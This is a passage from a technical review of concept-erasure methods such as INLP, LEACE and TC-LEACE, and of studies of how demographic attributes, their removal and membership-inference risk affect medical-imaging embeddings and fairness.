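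The study's gender accuracies for the two weakest adversaries match those for the untreated embeddings to the last digit, which may be a copying error. On a second dataset, the neural probe for gender scored exactly 0.5343 at every adversary strength. It was probably predicting the same gender for everyone, so this result is weak evidence of how much a working nonlinear attacker could learn.

For the discharge notes, Liu and colleagues attached the adversary to the last-token vector of a language model and trained only a small set of added weights. Afterward, a linear probe predicted recorded race with 20.3% accuracy and a neural probe with 20.6%, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Summary quality barely declined. But the adversary had little to remove, since the same training without it already gave only 23.0% and 21.9%.

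The protection also weakened with further training. After another 800 steps, the neural probe's accuracy was back up to 22.8%. A much stronger adversary halved the summary score without hiding race any better. Race is easier to predict from the mean-pooled vector, and when an adversary was trained on that vector instead, the best result still left the linear probe at 30.8% accuracy. A simpler method, deleting the main directions of variation from stored last-token vectors, gave probe accuracies of 20.5% and 21.2%. With 2,500 test notes, differences of this size could easily be chance, so it's unclear whether the adversarial training was worth the effort.

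### Iterative nullspace projection

A hospital often can't retrain the encoder, but it can edit the finished embeddings. Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, does this in rounds. The hospital trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and takes its list of weights, w. It then changes every embedding x to

x − (w·x / w·w) w

This removes the part of x that lies along w, so the classifier now gives everyone the same score. The hospital trains a new classifier on the result, removes its direction too, and continues until a new classifier does no better than guessing. (The "nullspace" is the set of vectors for which w·x is zero.)

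INLP can remove far more dimensions than it needs to. The direction a classifier uses is generally not the direction in which the group averages differ, so each round leaves some of that difference in the embeddings. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) used INLP to remove information about 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the embeddings of the language model BERT. Twenty rounds removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. The paper's own method removed 17 dimensions.

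### LEACE and linear guardedness

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a method from Belrose and colleagues, needs only one step. It is designed to achieve linear guardedness, meaning that no linear classifier can predict the attribute from the embedding with a lower loss than the best constant guess. Belrose and colleagues proved that an embedding has this property exactly when every group has the same mean embedding.

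Half of the proof relies on the convexity of common training losses, such as the logistic loss. With a convex loss, the average loss over a set of predictions is never lower than the loss of their average. A linear classifier's average prediction for a group depends only on that group's mean embedding. If women and men have the same mean embedding, they get the same average prediction, and giving everyone that prediction would do at least as well as the classifier.

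LEACE makes the means equal with this formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here x is a patient's embedding and μ is the mean embedding over all patients, so x − μ is how this patient differs from the average. W "whitens" that difference by rescaling and combining its numbers so that, across patients, they are uncorrelated and vary equally. P keeps only the part along the directions associated with the attribute (just one direction for a yes-or-no attribute such as the presence of a chest tube). W⁺ converts this part back to the original scale, and LEACE subtracts it from x.

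Many other linear edits would also make the means equal, but Belrose and colleagues proved that this one changes the embeddings least, measured by average squared distance. The hospital needs labelled patients to calculate W, P and μ, but can then apply the formula to anyone without knowing whether they had a chest tube.

In one test, LEACE removed gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies, and a classifier used them to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in the share of a profession's members correctly identified fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the profession classifier was retrained on the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement. This matters for the hospital because outside teams would train their own detectors on whatever it released.

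### Equal means can still reveal the group

An example shows what LEACE does not remove. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women and men, and each embedding consists of two numbers, a and b. For women, a is 1, and b is 1 for half of them and −1 for the other half. For men, a is −1, and b is 3 for half of them and −3 for the other half.

| | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Women | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (0, 1) and (0, −1) |
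| Men | (−1, 3) and (−1, −3) | (0, 3) and (0, −3) |

The mean of b is 0 in both groups, so the group means differ only in a. LEACE therefore sets a to 0 for everyone and leaves b unchanged. Both groups now have the mean (0, 0), and a logistic regression trained on these embeddings can't do better than giving everyone a probability of one half. But the size of b still reveals the group, because b squared is 1 for every woman and 9 for every man.

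Even the linear guarantee applies only to the losses used in training, not to the number of correct answers. A linear rule that classifies people as men whenever b is above 2 is correct for three-quarters of these people, but ordinary training of a linear classifier wouldn't find it.

He and colleagues found a similar weakness in real embeddings. They applied LEACE to embeddings from four image encoders, using CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for 40 traits such as smiling. On the photographs used to fit LEACE, a linear probe for the erased trait had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new people, for whom the group means are only roughly equal, linear probes reached 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks 0.86 to 0.90.

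### Erasers aimed at nonlinear attackers

In the example, an eraser could stop nonlinear attackers by replacing b with its sign, so that everyone has either 1 or −1. This would also destroy any other information in the size of b, such as how severe an illness is. When an embedding has hundreds of numbers, finding the right change is much harder than averaging two groups. Belrose and colleagues suspect that nobody can block nonlinear attackers in general without damaging the embedding, unless they know in detail how the data arose.

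Akbari and colleagues attempt this with Obliviator, a method that measures dependence using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. The criterion adds up how strongly smooth functions f of the embedding and g of the attribute vary together. In the example, f(b) = b² would reveal the dependence that doesn't appear in the means. With a suitable family of functions, the criterion is zero only if the embedding and the attribute are fully independent.

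Obliviator trains a network to reduce the embedding's dependence on the attribute while preserving its links to the original embedding and, where labels exist, to the main task. It then rearranges the result to make useful information easier to keep, and repeats both steps. Earlier kernel methods also transformed the embedding with nonlinear functions, but they protected only against attackers using linear models in the transformed space.

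Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on text, using several nonlinear attackers and reporting the result of the most successful one. The attributes were the gender of people in biographies and the race associated with the dialect of social media posts. On BERT embeddings fine-tuned for the main task, the attacker's accuracy after the best older methods was still 12 to 14 percentage points above guessing, depending on the dataset. Obliviator reduced it to about the level of guessing.

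The loss in main-task performance depended on the encoder and the available labels. Obliviator caused a larger loss when it had no labels for the main task. With labels, it could hide gender in embeddings from a DeepSeek language model with only a mild loss in predicting professions. When the researchers strengthened the relationship between race and the main task in the data, hiding race reduced accuracy more. They attribute this to biased estimates from skewed samples, though a stronger relationship would make the two harder to separate even with unbiased estimates.

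Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learn a projection that aims to match the groups' whole distributions, not just their means. They chose a projection partly because a more flexible transformation could destroy unrelated information, and they call nonlinear erasure largely an open problem. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train a network to produce a code independent of the attribute. A second network must rebuild the original embedding from this code and the attribute, which discourages the code from losing other information. They prove that a code with both properties guards against nonlinear attackers. Training may not achieve independence on a particular dataset, so testing with newly trained attackers is still the natural way to check.

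### Why two kinds of protection conflict

All of these erasers are designed to hide the attribute across the whole population. He and colleagues argue that this is the wrong goal when an organisation releases embeddings for a particular task. In their chest-tube example, the hospital only needs to hide what the embedding reveals about the attribute beyond what the diagnosis already reveals.

One test used 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. Of the 1,423 with a chest tube, 88% also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. The difference between these shares, β = 0.77, measures how strongly the attribute (a chest tube) is associated with the task label (a collapsed lung).

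Suppose an erased embedding hides the tube within each diagnosis, so that patients with and without a tube have the same mean if they have the same diagnosis. Take any linear score computed from it, and let its mean be g₁ for collapsed lungs and g₀ for everyone else. The overall means are then

with a tube: g₀ + 0.88 (g₁ − g₀)

without a tube: g₀ + 0.11 (g₁ − g₀)

and they differ by

β (g₁ − g₀)

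LEACE requires this difference to be zero, which is possible only if β is zero (tubes and diagnoses are unrelated) or g₁ equals g₀ (the score no longer separates the diagnoses on average). Otherwise, the hospital can't have both kinds of protection. For instance, a detector that gives patients with a collapsed lung a score of 1 and everyone else 0 reveals nothing beyond the diagnosis, yet its mean score is 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for those without.

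To make the overall means equal while keeping a useful detector, LEACE has to offset this difference, which it can do by lowering the scores of patients with tubes relative to others with the same diagnosis. This harms the detector and leaves a difference that an attacker who knows the diagnosis can use.

A stronger eraser has the same conflict, because the argument applies to any function of the embedding. If an embedding is fully independent of tubes but still contains information about a diagnosis associated with them, it must also contain information about tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. This can happen even when tubes and the diagnosis are not associated. For example, suppose tubes and collapsed lungs occur independently, each in half of the patients, and an embedding is 1 when a patient has exactly one of the two and 0 otherwise. The embedding alone contains no information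 about tubes, but together with the diagnosis it determines whether each patient has one.

SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, preserves the covariance between the embedding and the task label while making the overall means equal. By the same proof, it must leave information about tubes within at least one diagnosis. SPLINCE and LEACE gave similar results on the X-rays, with AUROCs for retrained linear classifiers differing by at most 0.009.

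### The ceiling and TC-LEACE

An attacker who knows only the diagnosis can achieve an AUROC of at most

½ + |β| / 2

which is 0.886 for these X-rays. If the embedding revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis, no attacker could exceed this ceiling. An attack above the ceiling therefore proves leakage, but an attack below it doesn't prove safety, since the attacker may be using the diagnosis poorly while still learning something extra from the embedding.

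He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE, to remove only the extra information. It uses the LEACE formula, but P now covers up to two directions: the one associated with tubes among patients with a collapsed lung, and the one associated with tubes among everyone else. The difference between the diagnoses can remain in the embeddings. The hospital needs both the tube and diagnosis labels to fit TC-LEACE, but doesn't need either to apply it.

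The table shows AUROCs for RAD-DINO embeddings. Unless otherwise noted in the row, the attacker was either a logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever performed better on separate data.

| Prediction | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, within the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, within the same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
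| Collapsed lung, linear detector | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the attacker still predicts tubes among patients with the same diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.771. LEACE would nevertheless pass two common audits here, because a linear probe on the fitting data scores exactly 0.5 and the attack from the embedding alone scores 0.804, which is below the ceiling.

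TC-LEACE protects about as well as LEACE by this measure and avoids 76% of the linear detector's loss. An audit that ignored the diagnosis would wrongly rank TC-LEACE as the leakier method, because it is designed to keep the link between tubes and diagnoses. It protects no better than LEACE against neural networks, so a hospital worried about such attackers would gain a better detector from TC-LEACE but little extra privacy.

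The linear attacker did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, probably because very few patients had a tube without a collapsed lung, which left only about 100 examples for estimating one of the two directions. When the team fitted both erasers on the released embeddings, the linear attacker's AUROC within the two diagnosis groups was 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. With two other encoders, the attacker chosen on separate data did slightly better within a diagnosis after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, by 0.025 and 0.023. But the neural network alone was the stronger attacker there, and its AUROC rose by only 0.010 and 0.004, which could be due to chance.

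### Who bears the cost of LEACE

Most of the linear detector's loss in performance after LEACE came from comparisons between patients with and without tubes. Before erasure, the detector had an AUROC of 0.949 for distinguishing X-rays with both a collapsed lung and a tube from X-rays with neither. LEACE reduced this to 0.614, which made collapsed lungs with a tube harder to detect than those without one. After TC-LEACE, the AUROC was 0.887.

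He and colleagues derived a formula for this loss. In its simplest form, with normally distributed scores and equal separation in both groups, the AUROC for these comparisons after erasure is

Φ((1 − β) · Δ / √2)

where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Δ is the distance between the average scores of patients with and without a collapsed lung, within either tube group, in standard deviations. Without the erasure the formula would have Δ in place of (1 − β) · Δ, so a strong association removes most of the separation. If the AUROC within each group is 0.886, as it was for patients without tubes, a β of 0.77 lowers the AUROC for these comparisons to about 0.61.

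The formula uses only statistics from the original embeddings, so a hospital can estimate how much detector performance it would lose before erasing anything. For all comparisons between the tube groups on the X-rays, the formula predicted a loss of 0.146 in the detector's overall AUROC, somewhat more than the actual loss of 0.128. The formula applies only to linear detectors, and the neural network lost just 0.021 in total.

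Post-hoc orthogonalization, another published defence, made the leakage worse. It estimates the average difference between the embeddings of patients with and without a tube, then subtracts it from the embedding of each patient who has one. Much of that difference comes from the diagnosis, so subtracting it shifts patients with tubes away from others with the same diagnosis and makes them easier to recognise. Across three encoders, the neural attacker's AUROC within the same diagnosis was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than with the original embeddings.

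### Tests on 85 pairs of facial traits

Measuring how the results depend on β requires more than one pair of labels from one hospital, so He and colleagues chose 100 pairs of CelebA traits in advance, with one trait as the task and the other as the attribute to hide. In the most strongly associated pair, the task was to detect smiling and the attribute was high cheekbones. Eighty-five pairs had enough photographs of every combination of the two traits, and the absolute value of β in these pairs ranged from 0 to 0.684.

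After LEACE, attackers who knew the task label still predicted the hidden trait with an average AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the encoder. At least 91% of the original leakage, measured as AUROC above 0.5, remained. A formula estimated the relevant part of the linear detector's loss in advance, and its estimates explained 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs.

TC-LEACE helped mainly when the traits were strongly associated. Among the third of pairs with the largest β, it avoided about two-thirds of the linear detector's loss on comparisons between the trait groups. Among the third with the smallest β, it was very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, the planned test of whether it reduced this loss did not reach significance after correction for multiple tests, with p-values between 0.056 and 0.109. The evidence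 for using TC-LEACE is therefore good for strongly associated pairs, such as chest tubes and collapsed lungs, and poor for the rest.

TC-LEACE also requires the hospital to know which task the embeddings are for. An eraser fitted for detecting collapsed lungs may remove too much or too little for a team studying fractures. The hospital could release a separately erased version for each task, but a recipient who matched the rows of two versions might recover some of what was removed from each, since a direction missing from one could remain in the other.

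## Experiments that test whether predictions depend on encoded attributes

Erasers such as LEACE can also help researchers identify what a classifier relies on. If a detector for collapsed lung uses the patient's sex, removing sex from the embeddings should make it worse. Three studies from 2026 applied this idea to medical images. In all three, how easily a probe could read an attribute was a poor guide to its effect on predictions, but the results seem to conflict on whether removing the attribute makes a system fairer.

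### The removal design

The researchers train a disease classifier on frozen embeddings and measure its AUROC on new patients. They then remove the attribute from every embedding, train a new classifier on the result and measure again. The difference is the dependence on that attribute:

dependence = AUROC(original embeddings) − AUROC(embeddings without the attribute)

Researchers can also compare the two classifiers on other measures, such as the gap in missed disease between age groups or how easily an attacker can tell whose records were in the training data.

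Retraining matters because the old classifier learned its weights from the original embeddings and might fail on altered ones for that reason alone. But a new classifier can make up for the lost information by using other features. If performance drops only slightly after retraining, a classifier can do without the attribute, but the original one may still have used it.

A large loss is also ambiguous, because removing an attribute can harm a detector that never used it. The proof by He and colleagues in the previous section implies this, since removal makes the groups' average scores equal even when one group has more disease. Suppose 30% of patients have heart failure, and X-rays show fluid in the lungs of 44% of them and 24% of everyone else. A detector for the fluid ignores heart failure and has an AUROC of 0.80, whichever groups the patients come from. By He and colleagues' formula,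 removing heart failure from the embeddings would lower the AUROC by about 0.011. The loss is larger when the attribute and the finding are more strongly associated.

### Twenty-four attributes in chest X-rays

Kim and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 230,697 chest X-rays from 60,518 patients at the Boston hospital. Their 24 attributes were age, sex, race, body mass index and 20 medical conditions from hospital diagnosis codes. They used six frozen encoders, none of them trained on these X-rays, to predict ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs. For each combination of attribute, encoder and finding, they removed the attribute and retrained a logistic regression, which gave 1,440 measurements.

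To remove an attribute, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the embedding from the attribute, then subtracted the prediction. For a yes-or-no attribute, this means subtracting each group's average embedding from the embeddings in that group. The table shows some of the results, averaged over encoders and findings.

| Attribute | Probe's AUROC | Loss of AUROC after removal | Association with findings |
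|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 | 0.383 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.347 |
| Age | – | 0.012 | 0.226 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 0.011 | 0.354 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.830 | 0.0015 | 0.237 |
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 | 0.091 |
| Smoking history | 0.649 | under 0.001 | 0.109 |

For age, which is continuous, the probe explained 55.5% of the variation. Sex was the easiest attribute to decode from the embeddings, but removing it barely reduced predictive performance. Removing heart failure, which was much harder to decode, reduced performance the most.

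The last column gives the average absolute value of the logarithm of the odds ratio over the ten findings. If a finding appears on 40% of X-rays from patients with a condition and on 20% of X-rays from other patients, the odds are 40/60 and 20/80, and their ratio is about 2.7. A ratio of 1, whose logarithm is 0, means no association.

The size of the logarithm explained 50.6% of the variation in dependence. For the yes-or-no attributes, adding the probe's AUROC to the regression explained only another 0.6%. The association result follows partly from the design, since a classifier can't gain much from an attribute that carries little information about the finding, and since removal itself does more harm when the association is strong. The AUROC result is more informative because it is direct evidence against treating a successful probe as a sign of bias.

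Although race and age had similar average associations with the findings, removing age reduced performance eight times as much as removing race. Kim and colleagues suggest that race is associated with only a few of the findings, largely through illnesses more common in one group.

Even the largest of these losses is small. In the experiment by He and colleagues, removing chest tubes lowered a linear detector's AUROC by 0.176. The association there was far stronger. From the published counts, the odds of a collapsed lung were about 60 times as high for X-rays with a tube. The detector also appears to have used the tubes themselves, because its scores predicted which patients had a tube with an AUROC of 0.909, whereas perfect diagnosis of collapsed lungs would give only 0.886.

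Kim and colleagues checked their main result in several ways. The order of the attributes was almost the same for all six encoders, with rank correlations of at least 0.969. The result could have been circular, since a doctor may diagnose heart failure partly from the X-ray. But leaving out the five conditions that doctors diagnose with the help of images barely changed the regression slope, from 0.029 to 0.027.

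The result is less useful for prediction. A regression fitted to nine findings predicted the size of the losses for the tenth better than a constant guess in only six of ten cases. The odds ratios and losses also come from the same hospital, where most of the X-rays were portable ones of very ill patients. Kim and colleagues recommend that each hospital calculate its own odds ratios and use them to decide which attributes to examine first.

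These results cover only linear use of the attributes. After linear removal, a small neural network could still predict sex from the embeddings with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with an AUROC of 0.91. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment for five attributes with a nonlinear eraser. The attributes ranked in the same order by loss, and the losses for sex and race were about a fifth of the loss for heart failure.

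Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered the overall AUROC by 0.026 but did not narrow the AUROC gaps between sexes and between age groups. On average, the gaps widened by 0.0003, with a 95% confidence interval from a narrowing of 0.0010 to a widening of 0.0016. Among individual findings, the gap shrank from 0.018 to 0.006 for fluid around the lungs and grew from 0.031 to 0.038 for collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis).

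The gap between the best and worst of four racial groups was 0.071. Removing race changed it to 0.070, and removing the two heart conditions widened it to 0.079. Some of this gap may be due to chance, since the groups had similar AUROCs when averaged over findings, between 0.752 and 0.767.

### Shortcuts and shared biology

Glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. If removing age makes a glaucoma classifier worse, the classifier may have been treating old-looking eyes as diseased. But removing age may also have removed signs of glaucoma that resemble signs of age. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Ritvij Sharma calls the first explanation a "shortcut" and the second an "overlap", and proposes a test to tell them apart.

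The test pairs each ill patient with a healthy patient of the same sex who is at most two years older or younger. Age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis among these pairs, so a classifier can't gain from using them. If removing age and sex information from the embedding still lowers the AUROC, the embedding must store signs of the disease along the same directions as age or sex.

Removing any two directions from an embedding can do some damage, so the test includes a control. Sharma randomly reassigned age and sex among the patients, removed the directions built from these false labels, and calculated

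excess loss = loss from removing real age and sex − average loss from removing shuffled age and sex

This control can change the conclusion. In an early layer of one encoder, removing age and sex from X-rays of enlarged hearts lowered performance by 0.023, even among patients of similar age, but removing the shuffled labels lowered it by 0.024. Without the control, the first drop would have looked like a clear overlap.

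Sharma averaged the excess loss over 20 random pairings. The experiments covered four tasks: detecting glaucoma in two collections of retinal photographs (ODIR-5K and PAPILA) and detecting two findings in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each task was tested with three encoders, for a total of 12 settings. The table gives the range over the three encoders.

| Task | Loss, all patients | Excess loss, matched on age | Excess loss, matched on age and sex |
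|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 0.008 to 0.022 | up to 0.008 | under 0.001 |
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 0.032 to 0.090 | none | not tested |
| Enlarged heart | 0.016 to 0.026 | 0.002 to 0.008 | under 0.001 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.013 to 0.022 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

Removing age and sex lowered the AUROC in all 12 settings, and matching eliminated the excess loss in each. Matching on age alone left a small loss for glaucoma in ODIR-5K and for enlarged hearts, which disappeared when Sharma also matched on sex. PAPILA had only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well. Sharma concludes that all 12 losses are best explained by demographic shortcuts.

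Sharma checked the test by altering the data so that the correct result was known. Using healthy eyes from younger people in ODIR-5K made age a better clue to glaucoma and nearly doubled the loss for one encoder, from 0.030 to 0.058. The excess loss after age matching stayed about the same, as it should. Sharma also created an overlap by shifting the embeddings of ill patients along the age direction. The test detected it in X-rays, with an excess loss of 0.010 for a shift of 0.25 standard deviations and 0.024 for a shift of 0.5. In a separate check with labels that depended on true age, the test wrongly reported an overlap in 3 of 6 trials with one encoder. The excess loss in these false results reached 0.005, which Sharma therefore treats as the smallest the test can resolve.

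The evidence against an overlap is weaker for retinal photographs than for X-rays. In ODIR-5K, the half-deviation shift raised the loss for all patients from 0.022 to 0.125, but the excess loss among matched pairs was only 0.007, because the classifier could recover most of the missing signal from other directions. A natural overlap could therefore easily go undetected even if it caused the entire original loss of 0.022.

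The matched test also isn't enough to justify the word "shortcut". When a disease is more common in older people, removing age can harm even a detector that doesn't use age, as in the heart failure example. Matching would eliminate that loss too. For cataract, removing age and sex lowered performance by 0.010 to 0.012, and the loss disappeared after matching, as it did in the 12 settings. Yet the paper describes cataract as a disease without a shortcut.

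Separate evidence suggests that the glaucoma classifiers do respond to age. Among healthy eyes in PAPILA, the ten with the highest glaucoma scores belonged to people 15 years older, on average, than the ten with the lowest. An ophthalmologist who didn't know the ages or scores found no difference in optic disc shape between the two groups. The healthy people in this collection are younger than the patients, so a classifier trained on it can improve its predictions by using age.

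In PAPILA, retraining part of the encoder raised the correlation between the glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. The AUROC for glaucoma barely changed, from 0.826 with the frozen encoder to between 0.827 and 0.837. In the larger ODIR-5K collection, retraining raised the AUROC from 0.827 to about 0.91 and the correlation with age only from 0.11 to 0.15. A hospital that audits the frozen embeddings may therefore miss a shortcut that appears after another team adapts the encoder.

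### Encoding and membership risk

Askari and Golnari tested whether the patients whose demographics are easiest to infer are also the easiest to identify as members of the training data. They sampled 15,000 patients from the Stanford X-rays and used 10,500 of them for the membership test. For each combination of encoder and classifier type, they trained 200 classifiers, each on a random half of these patients, with every patient included in the training data of exactly 100 classifiers.

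They then compared the scores that a patient's X-ray received from classifiers trained with and without that patient. The score was higher when a classifier was more confident in the X-ray's correct labels. The risk for each X-ray was

risk = Φ( (m₁ − m₀) / √(v₁ + v₀) )

where m₁ and v₁ are the mean and variance of the scores from classifiers trained on that patient, m₀ and v₀ are those from the other classifiers, and Φ is the same function as before. A risk of 0.5 means that the scores reveal nothing about membership, and 1.0 means that they reveal it perfectly. A patient's risk was the highest among their X-rays.

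Askari and Golnari measured encoding for each patient as the probability that a linear probe gave to the patient's true sex, race or age group, adjusted for group size. They then calculated the rank correlation between encoding and risk, after accounting for factors such as the number of X-rays and how unusual the patient's embedding was.

In 72 tests on the Stanford data, no correlation was larger than 0.035 in either direction. A non-significant result alone wouldn't prove there was no relationship, so the researchers required the 95% confidence interval to lie entirely between −0.1 and 0.1. All 72 tests met this standard, as did 22 of 28 on the NIH X-rays. The six exceptions all concerned age and the most heavily trained networks. In these, patients whose age was easier to read had a slightly lower risk.

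Removing age, sex and race with LEACE also barely changed the risk of membership inference. For small neural networks trained on RAD-DINO embeddings, the attack's overall AUROC was 0.907 before removal and 0.913 after. For linear classifiers, it was 0.694 before and 0.695 after.

Neural networks leaked far more than linear classifiers on the same embeddings, although they diagnosed no better (0.766 against 0.772). For 59.6% of patients, the risk from the neural networks was at least 0.9, compared with 1.4% for the linear classifiers. In the example of the hospital that shares embeddings, an outside team could therefore lower the risk a lot by publishing a linear detector. Training the neural network for 5 passes through the data instead of 30 reduced the attack's AUROC to 0.694, still well above guessing, with no loss in diagnostic performance. The attack used many comparison classifiers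 with known members, which a real attacker would have to train.

Patients with many findings, rare findings or unusual embeddings tended to be at higher risk, which fits the earlier work by Knolle and colleagues on membership attacks. After the removal, neural networks could still predict sex from RAD-DINO embeddings with an AUROC of 0.994, so the experiment can't rule out that a more complete removal would lower the risk. But this seems unlikely, because there was no clear relationship between encoding and risk.

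### Does removal narrow the gaps?

The same removal clearly narrowed a fairness gap between age groups. Askari and Golnari measured underdiagnosis (ill patients labelled "no finding") with small neural networks as classifiers. With BiomedCLIP embeddings, the underdiagnosis rate for patients under 40 was 0.167 higher than in the largest age group, and LEACE reduced this gap to 0.054. With RAD-DINO embeddings, the gap fell from 0.136 to 0.101. Removal lowered the overall AUROC by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO.

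Kim and colleagues found no narrowing of age gaps, which seems to contradict this result, but they compared AUROCs within groups, whereas Askari and Golnari compared error rates at a shared threshold.

For example, the invented detector from the section on accuracy gaps gave younger patients scores that were one point too low, so the age groups had unequal error rates but the same AUROC. If removal raised those scores by one point relative to the older patients', the gap in error rates would disappear but the AUROCs would stay the same, so auditors who compared only AUROCs would miss the change.

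The race test by Kim and colleagues is especially limited in this way. Subtracting each racial group's average embedding shifts every linear score in the group by the same amount, so the ranking within the group doesn't change. The AUROC gap could change only because the researchers retrained the classifier. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether removing race would narrow gaps in error rates. They report larger gaps for race and age at a threshold (0.14 to 0.17 in the false-positive rate), but their removal test used AUROC.

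Other differences between the studies may matter too. Kim and colleagues removed age together with two heart conditions, while Askari and Golnari removed age, sex and race. Kim and colleagues also excluded the "no finding" label, the only label used for the underdiagnosis results. Measuring both kinds of gap on the same classifiers, before and after removal, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure.

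The reduction in the underdiagnosis gap may also depend on how completely LEACE removed information about age. Before LEACE, neural probes predicted age group with an AUROC of 0.820 from BiomedCLIP embeddings and 0.853 from RAD-DINO embeddings. Afterward, the AUROCs were 0.561 and 0.692. The gap shrank more for BiomedCLIP, whose embeddings retained less information about age. This compares only two encoders, but it fits the idea that the classifiers had been using age.

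The fairness result also has weaknesses. The confidence intervals come from only three repetitions, each with 3,000 test patients. For BiomedCLIP, the interval for the reduction was 0.073 to 0.153, so the gap seems to have shrunk, but by an uncertain amount. The published gaps are relative to the largest age group, so they don't show whether the classifier missed fewer young patients or more of the others. The underdiagnosis rate for patients over 80 went from 0.027 below the largest group's before the removal to 0.035 above it afterward. The Black–White gap on BiomedCLIP fell from 0.095 to 0.044, but the confidence interval for the change included zero.

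### Does sex matter?

Sex had almost no effect in two of the studies. Removing it lowered performance by less than 0.001 in the Boston X-rays, and the underdiagnosis gap between men and women was near zero in the Stanford X-rays before and after removal. Sharma, by contrast, attributes small drops in performance for glaucoma and enlarged hearts to sex.

Averaging could be part of the explanation. Kim and colleagues report the mean loss over ten findings, whereas Sharma's largest loss linked to sex, 0.008, was for a single finding. If one finding lost 0.008 and the other nine lost nothing, the mean would be 0.0008, which is consistent with Kim and colleagues' result. Sharma also removed age and sex together, so the remaining loss measures the contribution of sex only indirectly.

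The studies also use different collections of X-rays. Sharma's result for enlarged hearts comes from the NIH X-rays. Askari and Golnari audited classifiers on that collection and found that the underdiagnosis rate was 0.008 to 0.041 higher for women than for men. Sex may be more closely related to the labels in the NIH collection than in the others. A hospital can't tell from these studies whether sex information is harmless or harmful in its own data.

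### The case against demographic invariance

Some developers aim for demographic invariance, meaning that embeddings have the same distribution in every group and so don't reveal which group a person belongs to. Petersen and colleagues argue that invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness and can do harm.

Their main argument is that a classifier computes its predictions from the embeddings, so if the embeddings have the same distribution in men and women, the predictions do too. The classifier must then flag the same share of each group, which is called demographic parity. For breast cancer, it would flag the same share of men as women, which is wrong because the disease is much rarer in men.

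In general, if a fraction π₀ of one group and π₁ of the other has a disease, any classifier with demographic parity obeys

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

where e₀ and e₁ are the shares of wrong predictions in the two groups. If half of the older patients and a fifth of the younger ones are ill, the two error rates must add up to at least 30 percentage points. A perfect classifier is impossible, because it would flag 50% of one group and 20% of the other.

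In the example of the invented detector, this can make a helpful correction harmful. With these rates of illness, the detector's average score would be 3.0 for older patients and 1.7 for younger ones. Of the 1.3-point difference, 1 point is the unfair shift and 0.3 reflects real illness. An eraser that makes the averages equal removes the whole difference, so younger patients get scores that are too high for their health. The same problem might have affected patients over 80 in the Stanford data, in the opposite direction. If they are ill more often than others, equal averages would push their scores for "no finding" too high.

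A weaker goal is to make the embeddings alike only among people with the same diagnosis. A classifier built on such embeddings has equal error rates in both groups but can still flag more people in the group with more disease. Petersen and colleagues also object to this goal. Suppose women with a disease tend to come to hospital earlier than men, with milder signs. To match the embeddings of ill men and women, the encoder would have to give some mild cases in women the same embeddings as severe cases in men, so the same risk score would mean different things for the two sexes.

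Invariance also doesn't guarantee that the model handles similar patients similarly. If a disease looks different in two groups, the encoder can produce identical distributions of embeddings only by encoding similar images from the two groups differently. An alternative criterion is whether the prediction would change if the same patient belonged to another group, but this is hard to define for medical images. A "male version" of a woman's chest X-ray might need a different torso, different organ sizes and different signs of disease, and it's unclear which of these the model should be allowed to use.

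Three years later, an overlapping team, Parikh and colleagues, tested these claims by training models with two forms of invariance on five tabular datasets and on chest X-rays. For the results below, they deleted half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer, to make the groups differ more. The error-rate gap is the difference between the two groups' error rates, and the last column is the difference in how often a positive prediction is correct.

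| Data and goal | Probe for group, AUROC | Main task, AUROC | Error-rate gap | Gap in correct positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census, no invariance | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Dutch census, alike overall | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Dutch census, alike within each label | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Fluid in lungs, no invariance | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Fluid in lungs, alike overall | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
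| Fluid in lungs, alike within each label | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

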